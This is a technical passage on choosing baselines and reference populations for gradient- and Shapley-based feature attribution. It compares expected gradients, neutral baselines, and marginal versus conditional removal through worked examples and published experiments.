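Replacement values can also be learned instead of picked by hand. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns them by minimising a loss, and objects to some results from other baselines. In one example from census data, a capital gain of zero received a large positive score for the prediction that someone earned over $50,000 a year when the replacement values came from SAGE. The paper calls this abnormal, and it does look odd, but the score may still have been right for that comparison. A positive score requires only that the model's output tends to be lower with the replacement value than with zero, and people who expect a different score are usually assuming a baseline of their own.

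### Averaging over training inputs

If no single baseline works for every input, one option is to use many. *Expected gradients*, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

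In practice, each step picks one training input as the baseline, picks a random point on the line between that baseline and $x$, and computes the gradient there. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over the training data. A black pixel can now get credit, but only from comparisons with images that are not black at that spot.

Expected gradients can give a different attribution from using the average input as the baseline. Suppose a model scores danger as the squared distance of a patient's glucose from 5.0, so that both high and low readings count as dangerous. If the population has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the QDiabetes data, the mean baseline gives a reading of 5.0 an attribution of zero. Expected gradients gives it 0 − 0.36 = −0.36, because the reading's danger score is 0 and the average score across patients is 0.36. The negative attribution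 reflects that the reading is safer than most, which seems right.

For a linear model, however, averaging the scores over baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline, so a feature whose value equals its average still gets a score of zero. In the running example, expected gradients gives (1, 0), the same scores as breaking the correlation, because each comparison uses only the path between two inputs, and feature 2 has no effect on the output anywhere along that path.

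The method also converges more slowly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that, with the same number of samples, its scores came less close to satisfying completeness than those of integrated gradients with one baseline. The baselines are real photographs, but the points between them and the input are blends of two images, and most of them are off-manifold. Finally, someone still has to choose $D$, and that choice determines what the input is compared with.

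### What makes a baseline neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two pieces of advice about choosing a baseline. The first was to check that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to roughly $f(x)$, so people can read them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline.

Second, they advised that the baseline should carry no signal, because a near-zero output isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the model gives it a score of zero for "elephant." If this image were the baseline for explaining an elephant, it would pass the first check, but the explanation would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise both pass the two checks, and Sundararajan and colleagues preferred black mainly because it may show edges more cleanly. For text, they recommended replacing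 each word with an all-zero vector.

The first check makes sense for a classifier with a thousand categories, where a score near zero for "elephant" just means that the model detected no elephant. It makes less sense for a model like QDiabetes, where a predicted risk near zero is a definite claim that the patient is very unlikely to develop diabetes, rather than an absence of information.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define a neutral baseline by how people use the model. If a lender rejects applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, the neutral baseline is an input for which the model predicts exactly 10%. The features' Shapley values then add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the cut-off, which is probably what a rejected applicant wants explained. Izzo and colleagues tested this baseline on one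 synthetic and one financial dataset.

Many inputs can sit exactly at the cut-off, so requiring a neutral baseline does not determine which one to use. For example, suppose a model adds two unrelated features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, and has a cut-off at 0. The input $(3, -1)$ has an output of 2. The neutral baseline $(0, 0)$ gives scores of $(3, -1)$, but $(2, -2)$ is equally neutral and gives $(1, 1)$, and $(3, -3)$ gives $(0, 2)$. Each pair adds up to 2 because all three baselines have an output of 0, but the pairs differ on which feature mattered more and whether feature 2 raised or lowered the output.

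Morasso and colleagues add two conditions for choosing a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 50%. The baseline should be within the range of the data, and it should be the closest such point to the input. The second condition is meant to keep the line between baseline and input from crossing the boundary several times and picking up gradients from unrelated parts of it. Their algorithm searches for suitable points by starting from a real case and repeatedly stepping towards randomly chosen members of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches 50%.

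They tested this on four synthetic two-class datasets, the largest of which contained simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of them informative. In their examples, the recommended baseline gave only positive scores, whereas other baselines gave both positive and negative scores. They count this as an advantage, but it largely follows from the geometry. The shortest line from the boundary to the input leaves the boundary at a right angle, in the direction of the gradient, so each feature's difference from the baseline has the same sign as its gradient at the boundary.

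In the additive example, the closest neutral point to $(3, -1)$ is $(2, -2)$, which gives each feature a score of 1. If both features average 0, feature 2 is below average and lowers the output relative to a typical case, yet its score is positive. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the difference and the averaged gradient separately to recover the direction of each effect. That helps, but the scores alone no longer show which features count against a prediction.

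Another approach defines neutrality by the model's uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposes a baseline for which the model's output has maximum entropy, meaning that every class gets the same probability. With a thousand classes, each gets 0.1%, so this baseline also nearly follows the original advice to choose one with a near-zero score.

With two classes the idea is harder to defend, because an even split represents ignorance only when the classes are about equally common. If 2% of people have a disease, a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should estimate the risk at 2%, and would need strong evidence of illness to predict 50%.

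Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, adopt the same notion of neutrality but don't choose a baseline input in advance. Their method alters the actual image in small steps to move the prediction towards an even split, following the shortest route between the two sets of probabilities. It then adds up the gradients along the way. The final image serves as the baseline, and completeness holds relative to it even if its prediction doesn't quite reach the even split.

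This still relies on assumptions about what an uninformative image looks like. The steps include two terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes, and versions without either term scored worse on most of Martino and Tschiatschek's tests. They also say the route depends on how the input is represented, and that other kinds of data would need their own versions of these terms.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten earlier methods on six image classifiers. FRInGe had the highest average for five of the six on a test of whether the size of the scores matches the change in the model's confidence as pixels are restored. On ordinary deletion and insertion tests, the best of the earlier methods was a version of integrated gradients that gradually sharpens a blurred image. They suggest, plausibly, that this was because the tests removed pixels by blurring them.

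### Experiments that compare baselines

Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five tabular datasets, including records of credit card transactions, spam emails and criminal defendants. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, DeepLift, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. For each combination, they ran a deletion test, replacing the highest-scoring features with random noise and measuring the fall in the model's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. A steeper fall indicates better attributions.

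The uniform and maximum-distance baselines did worst and often did little or no better than a random control. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did about as well as averages over training data, and no baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise had done well in a similar test on photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, so results for one kind of data may not carry over to another.

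Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the data distribution, and their results fit that explanation. The constant baseline performed well, but they had rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero. If their constant was zero, as it usually is, it was also the mean, so the experiment provides little evidence about using zero with data in their original units. The blurred baseline is peculiar too, because columns in a table have no natural neighbours. Haug and colleagues blurred each record under 1,000 random column orderings and averaged the results. This presumably flattened most of the differences between features, which may explain why the blurred baseline performed almost identically to the constant one.

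*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison for photographs. Its method replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path that introduces an image's broad structure first and its detail later. An appendix tests how much the baseline matters, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Guided integrated gradients, the third method in the comparison, chooses its path to avoid regions where the gradient is large. The figures are insertion scores minus deletion scores, and higher is better.

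| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain integrated gradients nearly doubles its score when a blurred image replaces the black one. Kim and colleagues correctly emphasise that their own method varies least across baselines, which is useful to know. But their main experiments compared it with integrated gradients using a black baseline, the worst setting here for integrated gradients. The new method leads by 0.189 with black baselines but by only 0.010 with blurred ones. With the mean as the baseline, the guided version of integrated gradients beats both. The result of comparing two attribution methods can therefore depend on a baseline that neither method specifies.

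The figures don't show that blurring is the best baseline for integrated gradients in general. The score is computed by removing and restoring pixels, which also requires choosing a replacement, and Kim and colleagues don't state in the paper which one they used. If it was a blurred image, the test would favour explanations that also use one as their baseline.

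## The reference population and the question it asks

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income and adding their savings, both in units of €10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 5 gets a score of 11 and wants to know why it isn't higher.

That depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. In a population where income and savings both average 5, the average score is 15, and the applicant's attributions are

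$$\phi_{\text{income}} = 2 \times (3 - 5) = -4, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = 5 - 5 = 0.$$

In a population where income averages 3 and savings average 8, the average score is 14 and the attributions are 0 for income and −3 for savings. (Only the averages matter here, because the model is linear.) Income explains the whole gap between 11 and 15 when the comparison is with people who earn more, and savings explain the whole gap between 11 and 14 when it is with people who save more. Both answers are correct because they explain different gaps. The reference distribution determines which score the 11 is compared with. A fixed baseline does the same, as a population of one.

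People often ask why something happened without saying what they are comparing it with. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that someone who asks why an event happened wants to know why it happened instead of something more normal. They borrowed an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. The two answers are compatible because the wife is comparing today with other days and the doctor is comparing this man with other people.

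Kahneman and Miller also describe an experiment in which student and graduate nurses explained why they had gone into nursing. Students more often mentioned the merits of the profession, and graduates more often mentioned their own qualities. The difference disappeared when the question named an alternative, such as choosing another profession.

Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*. They want the person who needs the explanation to choose the references, rather than treating the choice as a technical setting. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted.

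Under norm theory, it also makes sense that a feature equal to its baseline value gets no credit, which had looked like a defect of baselines. People don't say that oxygen caused a fire unless its presence was unusual. Similarly, a feature that an applicant shares with every reference can't explain why the applicant's score differs from theirs.

### One reference at a time

Merrick and Taly start with a *single-reference game*, which replaces removed features with the values of one reference input $r$. Its value function is $v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, the same as for a fixed baseline. (They also subtract $f(r)$, which doesn't affect the Shapley values.) Averaging over references drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{R}$ gives

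$$v_{\mathcal{R}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\bigl[v_r(S)\bigr].$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the data distribution, this is marginal removal. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights, so it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after it:

$$\phi_i(v_{\mathcal{R}}) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\bigl[\phi_i(v_r)\bigr].$$

A marginal Shapley value is therefore the average of many comparisons, each between the input and a single reference. This doesn't apply to conditional removal, where the replacement values depend on which features are kept, so no single population of references works for every $S$.

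In one of their examples, a removal company hires only men who are good at lifting. The model outputs 1 for those applicants and 0 for everyone else. We can explain the output for a man who lifts well by working through each comparison separately.

| Reference | Share of applicants | Score for sex | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| man, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
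| man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The averages are the scores Merrick and Taly report for KernelSHAP. The imbalance seems right on their own contrastive reading, although they regard it as an artefact of the data because the model treats the two features alike. Nine in ten applicants are men, so being a man rarely explains why this applicant did better than another. Someone investigating sex discrimination should compare him with the women, which gives sex half the credit.

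Drawing each feature uniformly gives the features equal scores of 0.375, but only because it includes women who lift well, and this population has none. Irrelevant references can distort the scores for real examples much more. Merrick and Taly explained a model's low estimate of the chance that a particular person earned over $50,000 a year. With uniform draws, capital gains received almost all the credit, with a score of −0.79. The person had no capital gains, but neither did more than 90% of the people in the dataset. A uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero, so nearly all the references had capital gains.

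### What the average can hide

Scores with opposite signs cancel when averaged. Merrick and Taly found an example in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The model predicted 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening, and the hour of day got an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature in more than 60% of the single-reference games.

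To see what was happening, they sorted the references into five groups with similar attributions.

| Share of references | Average prediction | Score for hour | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |

Nine in the evening is busy compared with the quietest hours, presumably those of the night, and quiet compared with the busiest. The average of 3 is correct, but the hour matters much more to the model than such a small number suggests.

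Merrick and Taly say they chose to use five groups arbitrarily. The algorithm groups references by their attributions, so the members of a group may have nothing recognisable in common, and an analyst still has to work out what question each group corresponds to.

### How many references are enough?

In practice, software computes the average from a sample of references, usually called the background set. The averaging identity makes the sampling error easy to estimate. With $N$ references and a standard deviation of $s_i$ among feature $i$'s single-reference scores, a 95% confidence interval is

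$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many features, so methods often sample the orders in which features are added as well as the references. Merrick and Taly show that the same formula covers the error from both kinds of sampling, provided the orders and references are drawn independently and the estimate for each reference is unbiased.

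With 100 references, the hour's score in the bicycle model was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software issued a warning if a user supplied more than 100 references, because of the computation required. The interval from 100 references implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals among the single-reference scores. A bigger sample narrows the interval but doesn't reduce that spread, so the average can be misleading even when the interval is narrow.

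*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured how much the background sample affects SHAP rankings. Yuan, Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, using data from 44,918 admissions, and ranked its variables by their total absolute SHAP values over 13,476 of those admissions. They repeated the ranking with 100 random background sets of each size and compared the results in pairs.

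| Background size | Agreement on order | Agreement on quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Both measures split each ranking into quarters, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The right-hand column shows how closely two rankings agree on which variables belong in each quarter. The middle column uses a measure adapted from a test for machine translation, and shows whether neighbouring variables appear in the same order. This measure is so strict that if a quarter contains three variables and the last two swap places, that quarter's score falls from 1 to 0. So the 100 references that SHAP's documentation suggested were enough to show roughly how important a variable was, but not its exact rank.

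The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 1,000 references, agreement on order was 0.476 in the second quarter and 0.818 in the bottom one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. This is plausible, since middling scores may be close together, but part of the pattern comes from dividing the ranking into quarters. A variable can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down, but it can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one model.

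*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) suggests that better algorithms won't remove the problem entirely. It examines repeated runs with smaller background sets and reports that explanations still disagree even with improved ways of estimating the Shapley values. It also finds that explanations can be inconsistent when the model's prediction is confident.

### Choosing references on purpose

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Merrick and Taly examined a rejected loan application for which the model predicted a 28% chance of default. When they compared it with all applications, whose average prediction was 14%, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 10 percentage points, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. When they compared it with only accepted applications, whose average was 5%, recent accounts still contributed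 the most, at 11 points, but the other three together contributed 7 points, or about 30% of the gap. A rejected applicant would probably want to know about those three factors.

Even accepted applicants may be a poor comparison if most of them own homes and have had accounts for decades. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the 100 most similar people in the training data who got the opposite decision. In the lending example, if the cut-off is 14 and the nearest successful applicants average 4.2 for income and 5.6 for savings, the attributions are −2.4 for income and −0.6 for savings. Albini and colleagues also report whether each of the applicant's values is above or below the references' average, because a Shapley value alone doesn't indicate which way to change a feature.

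They tested this with simulated users on two lending datasets and one on wine quality. Each user changed only the few features that counted most against them, until the decision flipped. The size of the change was how far the values had to move relative to the rest of the population. On all three datasets, explanations based on similar successful cases led to the smaller change more often than those based on the whole training set or on everyone with the opposite decision.

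However, users of the new method used their own 100 references to learn which way to move each feature, whereas users of the rival explanations relied on a cruder guide, each feature's overall correlation with the outcome. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions.

In the geosciences, the reference can be a physical state. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a neural network on climate simulations to estimate the Earth's average temperature, without natural fluctuations such as El Niño, from a map of one year's temperatures. For one simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, and they explained this estimate using four baselines.

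| Baseline map | Output for baseline | Gap to explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | between 55°S and 55°N |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | mid-latitudes, including the Himalayas and eastern Asia |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

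Comparison with a map of zeros, a common default baseline, shows only that the network has learned that the tropics and subtropics keep the planet well above freezing. Comparison with the nineteenth century is more useful to someone studying global warming. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern that received little attribution, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard it.

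Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method here. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers who compare methods with different baselines may attribute differences in the results to the methods when they actually come from asking different questions.

They also suggest that a classifier needs only one uninformative baseline, because its classes already supply the alternatives. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) reports experiments that count against this. It aims to explain why a classifier chose one class over another, such as "apple" over "orange." Both fruits are round, so the explanation should highlight colour. But when the difference between the two classes' scores was explained using an all-zero baseline, the attributions hardly changed with the choice of alternative class.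 The score for "orange" stays near zero all the way from a black image to an apple, so it contributes almost nothing to the attributions.

They make the baseline a realistic image of the other class that is as close as possible to the original. If the question is why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the baseline keeps the shared left-hand curve, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. A generative network produces the image, and during training the classifier being explained predicts whether the image belongs to the other class.

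Shih and colleagues tested this on objects pasted onto background scenes. Credit should fall on whichever part, object or scene, differs between the two classes. They divided the average credit in the shared area by the average in the differing area, so lower scores are better. Integrated gradients scored 1.591 with an all-zero baseline and 0.747 with the generated one. Averaging over ordinary training images of the other class scored 0.846, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right class and comparatively little from the generator. When only the scene differed, even the generated baseline scored 1.027, meaning the shared object still got slightly more credit per pixel than the scene.

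### Can the explainer pick the answer?

If explainers can choose the references freely, they can pick ones that give a convenient result. The removal company, for example, rejects every woman, but it could explain the successful man's result by comparing him only with the other men who applied. Lifting would then get a score of 0.44 and sex would get 0, so the calculation would hide the discrimination even though it is correct.

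A lender has the same freedom. Our applicant's whole shortfall is attributed to income if the references average 4.5 for income and 5 for savings, and to savings if they average 3 for income and 8 for savings. Both groups have an average score of 14, so, as with neutral baselines, fixing the references' average score wouldn't determine the attribution. The lender would need to find real people with those averages, but a large dataset contains very many possible subgroups. The choice matters in practice because US credit rules require lenders to explain automated rejections by naming the key factors, as Albini and colleagues point out.

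But the choice can't be forbidden. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that some methods have a built-in baseline, even though the user doesn't supply one. For example, Mamalakis and colleagues describe multiplying each input by its gradient as using a baseline of zero.

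An explainer can state the references and justify them. Once they are fixed, the question has an objective answer. Higgs and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that imitates the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate what the attributions would be if the network had learned the physics. They did this separately for methods with built-in baselines and methods with user-chosen ones. The network's attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best.

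Stating the references also makes some abuses obvious. Anyone who read "compared with the other men who applied" would immediately ask what happened to the women. The purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of references. A rejected applicant has good reason to ask about similar people who succeeded, and someone investigating discrimination has good reason to ask about women. The choice is also more convincing if the explainer makes it before seeing the scores.

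People who receive explanations may still be unable to check them. Albini and colleagues observe that interpreting Shapley values usefully requires access to the background distribution, which a rejected applicant doesn't normally have. They argue that people can picture a group of similar customers more easily than an entire training set. An auditor with access to the model and the data could recompute the scores with other references to see whether the lender's explanation depends on an unusual choice of reference.

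## Removal that breaks correlations and removal that keeps them

After choosing a reference population, we still have to decide which of its members should supply the replacement values. Suppose the doctor wants to remove the 40-year-old woman's glucose reading of 6.2. The doctor could draw substitute readings from all the women in the records, or only from those who share her age, weight and medical history. Women with a history like hers probably have higher readings than women in general, so the two ways of drawing would give the 6.2 different amounts of credit.

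Drawing from everyone is marginal removal, and drawing from cases that match on the kept features is conditional removal:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The only difference is the condition after the bar, which restricts the draw to members of the population whose kept features equal $x_S$. If the kept and removed features are independent, the two averages are equal.

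Marginal removal breaks the link between kept and removed features, but it preserves the links among the removed ones because their values all come from the same case. Some methods draw each removed feature separately, which breaks those links too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this can change the result. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, and the features are both 0 in half of cases and both 1 in the other half. With both features removed, the average output is 0.5 if their values come from the same case and 0.25 if they are drawn separately.

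The names are confusing. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational," a usage that Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, trace partly to Janzing and colleagues. "SHAP" can refer to either kind. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but their KernelSHAP algorithm estimates those averages by assuming that the features are independent, so it computes the marginal version. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, accordingly use "SHAP feature attributions" for the marginal version.

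### What "interventional" means

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into an algorithm. The two are normally equal, but they can differ. For example, the doctor can type 5.5 into the risk calculator while the woman's blood glucose remains 6.2.

An "interventional" Shapley value describes how the calculator's output changes when someone types in different numbers. It does not predict what would happen if a drug lowered the patient's glucose to 5.5, because the drug might also change her weight, which is another input. Predicting the drug's effect requires a causal graph of the patient, whereas marginal removal requires only the model and a sample of records.

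Many papers, including *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also write the marginal average as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, which is easy to misread as describing an intervention in the world. The *do* is Judea Pearl's symbol for setting a variable instead of observing it, and causal researchers often use it for such interventions. In this formula it applies only to the model's inputs.

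### Both answers for the running example

In the running example, with its correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1, 1)$, marginal removal gives $(1, 0)$ whether the analyst includes features one at a time or removes them, so the marginal Shapley values are also $(1, 0)$. Conditional removal gives $(1, 0.8)$ for including and $(0.2, 0)$ for removing, and the conditional Shapley values are the averages of the two:

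$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 + 0.2) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 + 0) = 0.4.$$

If the correlation is $\rho$ instead of 0.8, the conditional scores are $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, both scores approach 1/2, even though the model uses only one of the two features.

The input $(0, 1)$ shows more clearly what the conditional scores mean. The output is 0, which is also the population average, and marginal removal gives both features a score of 0. Conditional removal gives $x_1$ a score of −0.4 and $x_2$ a score of 0.4. Someone who knows how the features are correlated and learns that $x_2 = 1$ should expect an output of 0.8, then revise that to 0 on learning that $x_1 = 0$. Conditional scores measure how such a person's expectation changes as each feature becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could be learned.

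Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulate a model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ in which every feature averages 0, and explain the input $(1, 1, 1)$. For a linear model the marginal score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, so the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of the correlations. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 and feature 1 is unrelated to them, the conditional scores work out as 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

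Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, marginal Shapley values recover each curve up to a constant, however strongly the features depend on each other.

### The case for breaking the correlation

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal from three premises:

1. What needs explaining is the algorithm's output, and the causes of that output are the algorithm's inputs.
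2. Measuring the effect of a cause requires setting it, not just observing it. When we observe a high value of one feature, we should also expect different values of the features correlated with it, and those may be what changes the average output.
3. Setting one input leaves the others alone. The inputs are correlated because of the world that supplies them, and typing a new number into one box does not alter the number in the next.

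The remaining inputs should therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, which is marginal removal. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the real world. Janzing and colleagues wanted it to discourage other researchers from trying to "improve" SHAP with more accurate conditional averages, because they thought the marginal averages that KernelSHAP used as an approximation were already the correct quantity.

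The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The first is a choice about what to explain, and a doctor who wants to know what a glucose reading indicates about a patient has not made that choice. The unchanged inputs in the argument also belong to a random member of the population, not to this patient, because keeping the patient's own values would leave nothing to average. So the causal premises rule out draws that depend on the kept features, but they don't determine which population to draw from.

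Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from an axiom. They call a feature a *dummy* if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. Their *dummy axiom* requires an attribution method to give every such feature a score of zero.

The dummy axiom concerns the model $f$, whereas Shapley's similar postulate, that a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, concerns the value function $v$. In the running example, feature 2 is a dummy in $f$. With conditional removal, adding it to the empty set still raises $v$ from 0 to 0.8, so the Shapley value for that game correctly gives it a share. Marginal removal always satisfies the dummy axiom, because if $f$ ignores feature $i$, adding $i$ to a set leaves the average output unchanged.

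Fixed baselines, uniform draws and any other replacement values that are independent of the kept features also satisfy the axiom, so it is an argument against conditional removal but doesn't favour marginal removal over these alternatives. Sundararajan and Najmi favour Shapley values with a single baseline, and suggest averaging over random baselines when no particular one is compelling.

The conditional scores look even stranger in another of their examples. Let $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, where $(x_1, x_2)$ is equally likely to be $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1.

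| Input | Output | Marginal score for $x_2$ | Conditional score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 100 | −0.67 | 16.1 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 101 | 0.33 | −7.9 |

The conditional score goes down when the feature goes up because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only together with $x_1 = 1$, so learning that $x_2$ is 0 reveals that the output is high. 16.1 is reasonable as a statement about information, but reading it as a statement about the model would lead to the false conclusion that low values of $x_2$ push the output up.

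Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on records of 442 patients to predict how far diabetes would progress over a year. The model used only three of the ten available features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), yet conditional removal gave scores to the other seven.

Some of that credit comes from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages. They averaged the model's output over patients whose values exactly matched those of the patient being explained, but few patients share an exact blood measurement. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature is enough to identify that patient, and all ten features get the same score. They point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would produce this result. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. A better estimate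 would remove the distortion, but it would still give credit to features the model doesn't use if they correlate with features it does use.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments add little to their argument. They computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone motion data, and compared them with the "true" contribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Marginal removal came much closer, but for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal removal could differ from it only through estimation error.

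### The case for keeping it

Marginal removal can create inputs that cannot exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset with two measurements and a third column that contains their product. If the measurements are 2 and 3, the product is 6. When the third column is removed, conditional removal would put the 6 back, but marginal removal keeps the 2 and the 3 and inserts a product from another record, such as −1. The model was not trained on anything like this, so its output there may have nothing to do with what it learned, but the output still goes into the average.

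Covert and colleagues' consistency argument, which treats the value function as a prediction from partial information, also supports conditional removal. But the most important practical advantage of conditional removal concerns proxies, features that stand in for something the model does not contain.

Redlining is the standard example. A lender that refuses applicants from certain neighbourhoods may in effect be refusing applicants of a certain race without recording anyone's race. If an auditor adds race to the features being explained, marginal removal must give it a score of zero because the model doesn't use it, but conditional removal can give it a substantial score. In the running example, if $x_2$ is a protected trait and $x_1$ is a permitted feature that correlates with it, conditional removal gives the trait 0.4 out of 1.

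Sundararajan and Najmi treat the same possibility as a danger. If a lender leaves a feature out of its model for fairness, a non-zero score could lead people to believe the model uses it. Merrick and Taly also object to giving credit to features that a model doesn't use.

How serious the danger is depends on how people interpret the score. A score of 0.4 is good evidence that the output varies with the trait, but no evidence that the model takes the trait as an input. It also doesn't show whether the connection is objectionable, because it depends only on the correlation and on the input's values, and would be the same if $x_1$ were a postcode or a record of missed payments. An auditor who finds a high score still has to check which permitted feature carries the association and whether the lender has a good reason to use it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find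 proxies, such as analysing the correlations directly.

### Is either choice safe?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a catch-22. They consider marginal removal "inherently misleading" because it relies on inputs outside the data distribution. Conditional removal requires estimating how the removed features behave for every possible set of kept ones, which is a large modelling task. It also raises the question of what should count as a feature, which has no obvious answer.

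The running example shows the difficulty. If the explanation covers only feature 1, that feature gets a score of 1. If the analyst adds feature 2, feature 1's score falls to 0.6, although the model, the input and the output have not changed. Any other correlated column added from the database would also take a share of the score.

Kumar and colleagues prove something similar for duplicate features. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent coin flips with values 0 or 1, the model outputs 1 only if both are 1, and the input is $(1, 1)$. The output for this input is 1 and the average output is ¼, so the difference to divide among the features is ¾.

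| Features in the explanation | $A$ | $B$ | $C$, a copy of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With conditional removal, including the copy raises $A$'s score and lowers the combined score of $B$ and its copy from 0.375 to 0.333. If $B$ is a protected trait and $C$ is a perfectly correlated feature that isn't protected, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for $B$ only because one included $C$ as a feature.

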